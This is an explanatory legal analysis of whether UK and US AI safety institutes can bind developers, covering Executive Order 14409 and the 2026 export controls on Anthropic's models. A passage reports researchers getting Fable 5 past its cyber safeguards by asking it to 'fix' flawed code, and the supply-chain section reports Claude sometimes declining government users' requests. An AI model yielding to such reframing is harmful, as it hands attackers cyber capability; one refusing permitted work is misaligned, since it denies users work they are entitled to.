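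The campaign group ControlAI says that the government, in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of proposals for expanding the use of AI in Britain, promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. Parliament had not passed an Act to do this by early December 2026. Statutory status alone would not make AISI's findings binding, since Parliament could give it a legal identity and a research budget without any power over developers.

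In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, praised AISI's expertise but stated that "AISI is not a regulator". It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the public body reach different safety assessments. The ten gaps it identified include the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment.

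Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The evidence also showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law (SCL). The developer of Model X could therefore accept all of AISI's test results and still declare the model safe to release under the company's own threshold.

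The committee wants ministers to use evidence from AISI to decide which risks are acceptable, and a separate regulator to enforce the limits. Its report is only a recommendation. The government normally replies to a select committee within two months, so a response would be expected in January 2027.

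## What the US center can lawfully decide

A developer could lawfully release a model even after CAISI announced that the model had crossed a threshold. The same is true for AISI, but the two countries' laws start from different principles. British ministers may generally do what a private person may do, whereas an American agency has only the powers Congress gives it, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). Congress has given CAISI no powers of its own, so the center depends on what the law allows NIST, and the Commerce Department above it, to do.

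### NIST's powers over companies

NIST's main statute, 15 U.S.C. 272, makes it a laboratory for science and measurement. NIST keeps the national standards of measurement, tests and calibrates instruments, helps industry develop technology and coordinates how federal agencies use private technical standards. None of these functions includes giving orders to a company. NIST publishes model rules for petrol pumps and shop scales, but they bind businesses only where states adopt them into law.

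The statute is most explicit about this limit in cybersecurity. In 2014 Congress directed NIST to support, on a continuing basis, voluntary, industry-led standards that reduce cyber risks to critical infrastructure. In that work, NIST's director may not require companies to design or make products in a particular way, and other agencies may not use the information companies give NIST for this purpose to regulate them. This protection shows that Congress wanted companies to be able to talk to NIST without giving evidence to a regulator. It is unclear whether it would cover the results of a hacking test on Model X.

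15 U.S.C. 278h-1, which became law in January 2021, specifically covers NIST's AI work. It directs NIST to support technical standards and guidelines for trustworthy AI, and allows it to build testbeds for examining how AI systems fail or come under attack. It also directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that could not require anyone to use specific products. NIST published the framework in January 2023, and a company does not violate federal law by ignoring it.

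CAISI's testing fits easily within this statute. A report that Model X had completed 14 of 20 week-long research projects would be a measurement, which is NIST's ordinary business. NIST could also publish a threshold for AI research automation as a guideline, but it would have the same status as the 2023 framework, so a finding that a model "has crossed the threshold" would place no duty on the developer.

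NIST has stronger powers to investigate building disasters than to investigate AI. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act, which lets NIST's investigators enter the site of a building disaster and subpoena evidence. Their conclusions are still only advice, so the 30 recommendations in NIST's 2005 report on the World Trade Center towers became law only where code-writing bodies adopted them and state or local governments enacted the codes. No comparable law lets NIST's staff enter an AI developer's premises or demand a copy of Model X.

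The Associated Press story carried by ABC News contrasted CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose researchers crash cars into walls, share the data and set national safety standards. Under 49 U.S.C. 30118, once the transportation secretary makes a final decision that a vehicle has a safety defect, the secretary must order the manufacturer to notify owners and fix it. CAISI's model tests may be as scientific as the government's crash tests, but no statute links a bad result in them to an order.

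### Standards that federal agencies must follow

Under 40 U.S.C. 11331, the Commerce secretary can make some of NIST's standards compulsory, but only for federal information systems. Agencies must follow these standards, though the president may disapprove or change them. The secretary's power covers systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf, but not national security systems, which have separate rules.

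The FIPS 140 standard sets requirements for the hardware and software that federal agencies use to encrypt sensitive information. Accredited private laboratories test each product, and a programme that NIST runs with Canada's cyber security centre decides whether to validate it. Agencies may use only validated products for this purpose. NIST's decision on a single product is therefore a binding finding, because no one has to make a further decision for it to change what agencies may lawfully do. A company whose product fails can still sell it to private customers.

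The same mechanism could in principle give a CAISI finding some force. NIST could draft a standard that barred agencies from running any model above a stated threshold on their systems, with CAISI deciding which models were above it. If Lutnick prescribed the standard, CAISI's finding that Model X was above the threshold would bind every agency the standard covered. The developer would lose federal customers but could still release the model.

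Section 11331 concerns federal information systems, so a standard issued under it would need to protect those systems. A capability threshold for models that might break out of the computers they run on would fit that purpose well, but one for models that can automate AI research would fit badly, since a model's ability to design experiments does not by itself endanger the agency using it. The department had prescribed neither kind of threshold by early December 2026.

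### An office the executive can reshape

CAISI outlived the executive order that prompted its creation, which shows that it rests on the Commerce Department's general authority to organise its own work. A 1950 reorganisation plan moved most of the department's functions to the secretary, who can assign them to any office. In June 2025, Lutnick used that authority to issue a statement giving CAISI its new name and revised tasks, including evaluating foreign AI systems and resisting what he called burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technology by foreign governments. He could not have abolished NIST this way, because Congress created it. He also could not have given CAISI any power that the department lacks.

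The White House also controls who leads CAISI, as its removal of Collin Burns in April 2026 showed. Congress made NIST's director a presidential appointee whom the Senate must confirm, but no statute creates the post of CAISI director or sets its qualifications, term or grounds for dismissal. Transformer wrote that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, Burns's former employer. If a future director announced a finding about Model X that the White House disliked, the White House could remove the director before the developer released the model on Friday.

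The administration also decides what the public learns about CAISI's work. In May, the Commerce Department, without explanation, deleted the section of its website describing CAISI's new testing agreements, according to Transformer. The halt to published assessments followed in June. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) places the reported instruction only days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The halt was probably lawful, because NIST's statutes do not require it to publish each evaluation. By contrast, the law requires the National Transportation Safety Board to publish a report on each accident it investigates.

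Anyone can request CAISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act lets agencies withhold classified material and confidential business information. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, forbids federal employees to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority. CAISI could therefore conclude that a model had crossed a threshold, and the developer might be the only outsider to learn of it.

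The control became more direct in October, when the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary of The Information's reporting, published by the Singaporean news site CNA. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage CAISI. In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed officials, and they may describe the same plan at different stages.

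Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Neither effect would change its legal powers. Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices advise the president and coordinate agencies, but they cannot order a developer to withhold a model.

Press accounts also differ on where CAISI sits within the government. The Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but the same story mentioned its "parent institute", which can only be NIST. Lutnick's 2025 statement also placed the renamed center within NIST. CAISI was therefore most likely still part of NIST in early December 2026, and no law protects its independence. Bills in Congress would give it a firmer legal basis.

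### Executive Order 14409, section 3

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the decision on which models are "covered frontier models" to another agency. Section 3 puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult the Commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, among other officials, but the order never mentions CAISI.

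Section 3(a) gave the departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold for the designation. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting a shorter list of officials, which leaves out the Commerce Department and NIST. Read strictly, "such a determination" might cover only the choice of threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray reads it as covering the designation of each model, which is the more natural reading because the order names nobody else to make that designation. Under either reading, CAISI can at most supply evidence.

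Only cyber capability counts under this clause, so a finding that Model X could carry out week-long AI research projects would be irrelevant. Model X might still qualify for designation based on its hacking ability, because a model that can write and run research code unaided may also be good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

Because the threshold is secret, a developer may not know whether its next model will cross it. The order lets the departments share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray also noted that the public, which can usually comment on federal standards, will have no chance to comment on the criteria. De Mooy argued that the government could publish more without exposing its methods. The government has long published the encryption key lengths and chip performance levels that trigger export controls, while keeping its own assessments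 classified. Publishing a similar threshold for AI would be harder because measurements of hacking ability depend on the test, whereas anyone can check a key length.

Section 3(b) required the same departments to design a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. They can give the government access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen their defences.

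Under the order, the 30-day review comes before release to trusted partners, who may receive a model well before the public does. News reports often describe it instead as a review before public release. The order has no penalty for refusing access, no criteria for choosing partners and no rule on what happens if the government has not finished by day 30. De Mooy proposed that release should be the default when time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

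An earlier draft of the executive order had allowed up to 90 days, rather than 30. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in May, then abruptly cancelled it after technology figures including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against the draft overnight. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new drug can go on sale. A law-firm summary on Mondaq described the cut to 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

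Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The May draft contained the same disclaimer. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later, when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models.

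The order therefore has a named decision-maker and a secret test, but the result places no duty on the developer. Designation matters mostly inside the government. For example, section 2 tells CISA to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If the NSA director designated Model X on Monday, the developer could decline the 30-day review and release the model on Friday without breaking the order. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part.

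### The framework of August 2026

The departments roughly met their 1 August deadline. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The White House decided not to publish the framework. Observers had expected to see the details because the order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework. An official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model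 evaluation framework* (2026) quotes a post by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people at the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without saying clearly what either phrase means. If that is accurate, the definition is wider than the order's in one way, because a national security risk need not involve hacking. An official could argue that Model X's research ability was such a risk. The definition is also narrower in that it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that published Model X's files would fall outside the framework even if the model could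 do everything a covered one could.

The sources also described rules for storing models in high-security environments and keeping detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part in the review. CAISI probably does some of the testing, since the Reuters summary gives it a role in the framework, but there is no sign that it makes the final decision.

In September, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or how to tell whether a model was covered. According to the article, officials had not let people photograph or scan the final text at the August meeting, so companies were relying largely on memory. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies that they would know a frontier model when they made one. CBS News' *White House framework for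 testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

Nobody had publicly identified a covered frontier model by early December 2026. The NSA may have designated one in secret, since the order does not require an announcement. The most obvious candidate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which in September became the first model to reach the highest cyber risk level in OpenAI's own safety rules, but nobody outside the process knows how that level compares with the NSA's threshold. The government also worked with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6 and received early access to a Google cyber model that month, as Forlini reported. Both reviews took place before the framework was final, so neither is good evidence of a designation.

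Some critics doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. De Mooy wrote that the reviews of summer 2026 had no legal basis and relied on government pressure and the companies' likely judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become expected practice. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, according to Lennett.

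Both criticisms can be right. A developer that depends on federal contracts and export permissions has strong reasons to cooperate if officials ask it to delay Model X. But that pressure comes from what other agencies could do to the company, and it would be much the same if CAISI had never tested the model. It also lasts only as long as officials choose to apply it. A developer that judged the political risk acceptable could refuse, and the government would then need a law that covered the case.

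### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, another body above the agencies, to coordinate federal AI policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) names three other senior officials at its head, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI.

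Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. The force can recommend such a duty to the president but cannot impose one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the force for lacking a durable strategy with congressional authorisation.

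CAISI has so far worked by agreement. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed Trump's voluntary safety accord in September, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord relies on company staff, outside auditors and board committees to check the models, so it gives CAISI's findings no particular status.

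### Whether a president could make findings binding

The president can direct CAISI's staff and choose who runs it, and might also try to order developers to obey its findings. The leading case against such an order is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman expected a strike to stop steel production, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that the president's power to issue the order had to come from an Act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave him that power.

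Courts now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Truman's power was at its weakest because in 1947 Congress had considered a power to seize plants and chosen other ways of handling strikes.

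An order banning the release of any model above a CAISI threshold would be in a similar legal position, or a slightly better one. Congress chose voluntary standards and a voluntary framework when it legislated on NIST's role in AI. The government could reply that Congress said nothing about dangerous models and that the president must be able to respond to an emergency. That argument would be strongest if a particular model were about to cause a specific disaster. It would be weak for a general rule about AI research automation, because the Supreme Court rejected Truman's order to seize steel mills even during the Korean War.

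Orders have more force inside the government. Agencies have to follow Executive Order 14434, Trump's September order on replacing the term "artificial intelligence". But *What's In A Name?* (2026), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private parties and carries no penalties. Companies can still use the old term, although in October Trump called anyone who kept using it "THE ENEMY". The law that governs NIST's AI work still uses it too, because only Congress can amend a statute. The order could only ask for a draft of a new legal definition within 60 days.

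A president can also use federal purchasing to influence developers. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the heads of defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's AI policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A similar memorandum could tell agencies to stop buying from any developer that released a model CAISI had placed above a threshold. The developer of Model X might delay the release to protect its federal business, but that would be a commercial choice.

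Conditions in new contracts would go further, because a developer that accepted them would be legally bound by them. Presidents have used the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 to set such conditions, but courts require them to be connected to economical and efficient purchasing. Several appeals courts held that President Biden's order requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19 probably went beyond the Act. A ban on releasing Model X to the general public would have a similarly loose connection to what the government was buying.

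A president who wants to bind companies that have no federal contract needs a statute, and some older ones might provide part of that authority. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial capacity, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in 2024 but had not completed them when Trump revoked the order. A future president could use the same approach to obtain test results for Model X. A reporting requirement would not oblige the developer to delay release, and most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

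Courts also examine whether a statute covers a president's use of it. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on foreign economic threats, did not authorise the tariffs Trump had imposed under it. The Act would be a poor basis for stopping Model X in any case, because it concerns dealings in which foreigners have an interest, so the developer could still release the model to Americans.

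| Possible presidential order | Who would have to obey | Friday's release of Model X |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies must stop using models that CAISI places above a threshold | Federal agencies | Lawful |
| Agencies must add a no-release condition to new contracts | Developers that accept the condition, if procurement law supports it | A breach of contract for those developers |
| Developers must report safety tests, under the Defense Production Act | Developers that the order covers | Lawful if the developer has reported |
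| No developer may release a model above the threshold | Nobody, unless a statute authorises the ban | Probably lawful, though the developer might have to go to court to establish it |

Even if a president validly ordered agencies to follow CAISI's findings, that president or the next one could revoke the order at any time, without asking Congress or testing Model X again. Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months.

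## When another US agency acts: the 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

A federal agency that already has statutory powers can restrict an AI model without a new presidential order. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export control law to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 for general use, with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic shut both down worldwide, and Lutnick withdrew the order 18 days later.

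### From the first warning to the withdrawal

The dispute began within days of Fable 5's release. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld, according to press reports collected in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Amazon had little reason to exaggerate, since it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

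Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Someone familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. The 90 minutes may have been a final deadline, but the accounts still conflict on how much warning Anthropic had.

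The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or any "foreign person" anywhere (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff in the United States. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. An individual who wilfully breaks export control law can face up to 20 years in prison.

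Anthropic could still lawfully serve Americans under the order, but it had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5.

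He withdrew the whole order on 30 June. In his letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols and releases for future models, and report any malicious activity. Anthropic had also added a filter to Fable 5 that blocked the technique behind the order in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault's (2026) *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

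CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No US law required the department to approve an AI model before its release. Legally, his approval consisted of lifting a restriction he had imposed himself.

### The two legal grounds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Usually, BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and a company checks whether it needs a licence to send one of them to a particular country.

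In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without relying on the published list. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issued broader public rules. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was unusual because it applied to every foreign person in the world. It was binding in the strict sense, since Anthropic's duties changed on receipt without a further decision.

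Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called this an odd choice for a worldwide order and noted that Lutnick had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, said that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some public support to the finding of risk, but that using this ground against every foreign person had no precedent.

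The second ground, 50 U.S.C. 4817, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also sets out a process for several agencies to identify those technologies together, with public notice and comment. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether his department had followed that process. They also asked who had evaluated the models and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities.

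According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because an is-informed letter does not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does. His answer fits the military intelligence ground better than the section 4817 ground, because Commerce can send a letter about military intelligence on its own judgement, while section 4817 refers to technologies that the agencies have already identified. Neither ground requires a finding from CAISI.

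### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce can require an export licence only if there is an export. The regulations cover sending a controlled item out of the country and also a "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A Fable 5 customer sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, while the model stays on remote servers.

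In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might be trying to control. The clearest is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers who could fix the problem.

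Commerce could instead control particular answers. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items. If Fable 5 gave someone abroad instructions for building a controlled cyberattack tool, those instructions might themselves count as technology. But Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help to build.

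The letter therefore depends on treating access to a running model as an export. Commerce never had to defend this in court, but the Harvard Law Review essay sets out its likely argument, which is that access can give away the technology through "distillation", where users train another model on the first model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would also need to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, to justify blocking foreign users altogether.

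Critics respond by citing BIS's past positions. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown noted that the opinions were still on BIS's website and that companies had relied widely on them.

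The regulations also distinguish between a program's source code, which programmers write and read, and its object code, which the computer runs. Giving a foreign person in the United States source code can be a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard essay argues that if the possibility of such laborious copying does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make answering a prompt one. The comparison is strongest for foreign users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export.

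In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The vote also suggests that BIS does not already have this power, although legislators sometimes pass a law simply to settle a doubt.

The critics have the better argument on access, mainly because Commerce would have to explain why it had abandoned its own published interpretation. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written after the letter was available, called the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

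Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the order, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). No judge therefore decided whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce can argue again that it is.

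### What the evidence was, and what CAISI contributed

The public argument over evidence was about Fable 5's safeguards. Neither side claimed that the models had crossed a stated capability threshold. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that Amazon's technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its statement, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026). The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, in which a user asks the model to review one set of code and fix its bugs. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them without any trick.

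Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who said she was the only outside expert to have read the underlying report, supported Anthropic. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, she said that Fable 5 refused to review flawed code for security problems but agreed when the testers asked it to "fix" the code, and that it also wrote test scripts after a few more steps. She considered this ordinary defensive work, not a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). More than a hundred security experts signed a letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions.

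Moussouris's account is the best public evidence about the technique, but it may not cover everything officials knew. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used it. Nobody has explained the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

CAISI's role is even less clear. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and AISI for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Transformer reported that CAISI also seemed to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that its director at the time, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's technical abilities. But Transformer concluded that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" and that its tests had little influence. By this account, the order came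 out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and business leaders, with Lutnick playing a smaller part.

Kessler described a more important role for CAISI. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and told the House committee that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. In S&P Global's report of the hearing, he did not say that CAISI had recommended the order.

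Both accounts could be accurate if CAISI supplied test results and others decided what to do about them. Publication of CAISI's assessments stopped in June, so outsiders cannot check whether its results supported the order. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser argued that the United States has no trusted, standard way to evaluate the security risks of such models, and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem.

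### The delay of GPT-5.6

That June, officials got OpenAI to restrict a release without sending it a letter. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI described this as a "short-term step" towards a wider release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

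The government later approved a wider release, which followed in July. Transformer found that CAISI was again only peripherally involved. Nothing in the public record shows that officials used a legal power, so OpenAI could probably have released GPT-5.6 to everyone without breaking any law. But it received the request while Anthropic's models were under export controls, which made the consequences of refusing easy to imagine.

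In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

### Model X under an is-informed letter

If CAISI announced a finding about Model X, Lutnick could send the developer an is-informed letter, and the developer would then need a licence before giving any foreign person access. The finding alone would not impose that requirement, and Lutnick could send the letter even if CAISI had never tested Model X.

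To rely on the military-intelligence rule, Commerce would have to connect Model X's research ability to a military intelligence service in one of the listed countries. The finding would not show that connection, because it comes from a test of how well the model runs experiments. Automated AI research fits more naturally within "emerging technology" under section 4817, but that section's process for identifying technologies would be hard to complete by Friday, and the developer could argue that Commerce had skipped it.

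A future letter might also have less effect than the one in June. Techzine reported that Anthropic was preparing to verify users' identities, presumably to comply with export controls. If the developer of Model X could already verify identities, it could release the model to Americans on Friday and exclude everyone else.

### Other federal powers

Four other powers might be used after a finding about Model X. None of them requires CAISI to test the model first, and none applies automatically if CAISI does test it.

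| Power | Who decides | What the decision requires |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain exclusion, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Secretary of War | A risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system |
| Supply-chain exclusion, 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Head of the agency | A risk that any person may sabotage or manipulate the agency's information technology |
| Defense Production Act | The president, or officials the president delegates to | A contract or allocation that is necessary or appropriate for national defence |
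| Ordinary purchasing | Each agency | A lawful reason for choosing another product |

Both supply-chain laws also require a written determination that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, used both supply-chain laws against Anthropic in March 2026 in a dispute over contract terms. His department wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

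Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, set aside the designation under section 3252 on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains that the law targets covert acts such as planting malicious code, so a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not an "adversary". Lin also found the designation to be unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government.

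The department had also failed to follow its own procedure. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. His four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale, and the record included no discussion of less intrusive measures.

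The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. Two of three judges held that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude under section 4713. Section 4713 refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and the majority read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

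The two courts applied different statutes, so both rulings can stand. Anthropic has challenged the September decision, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a 13 November article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The exclusion still applies, so defence contractors cannot use Claude in the work it covers.

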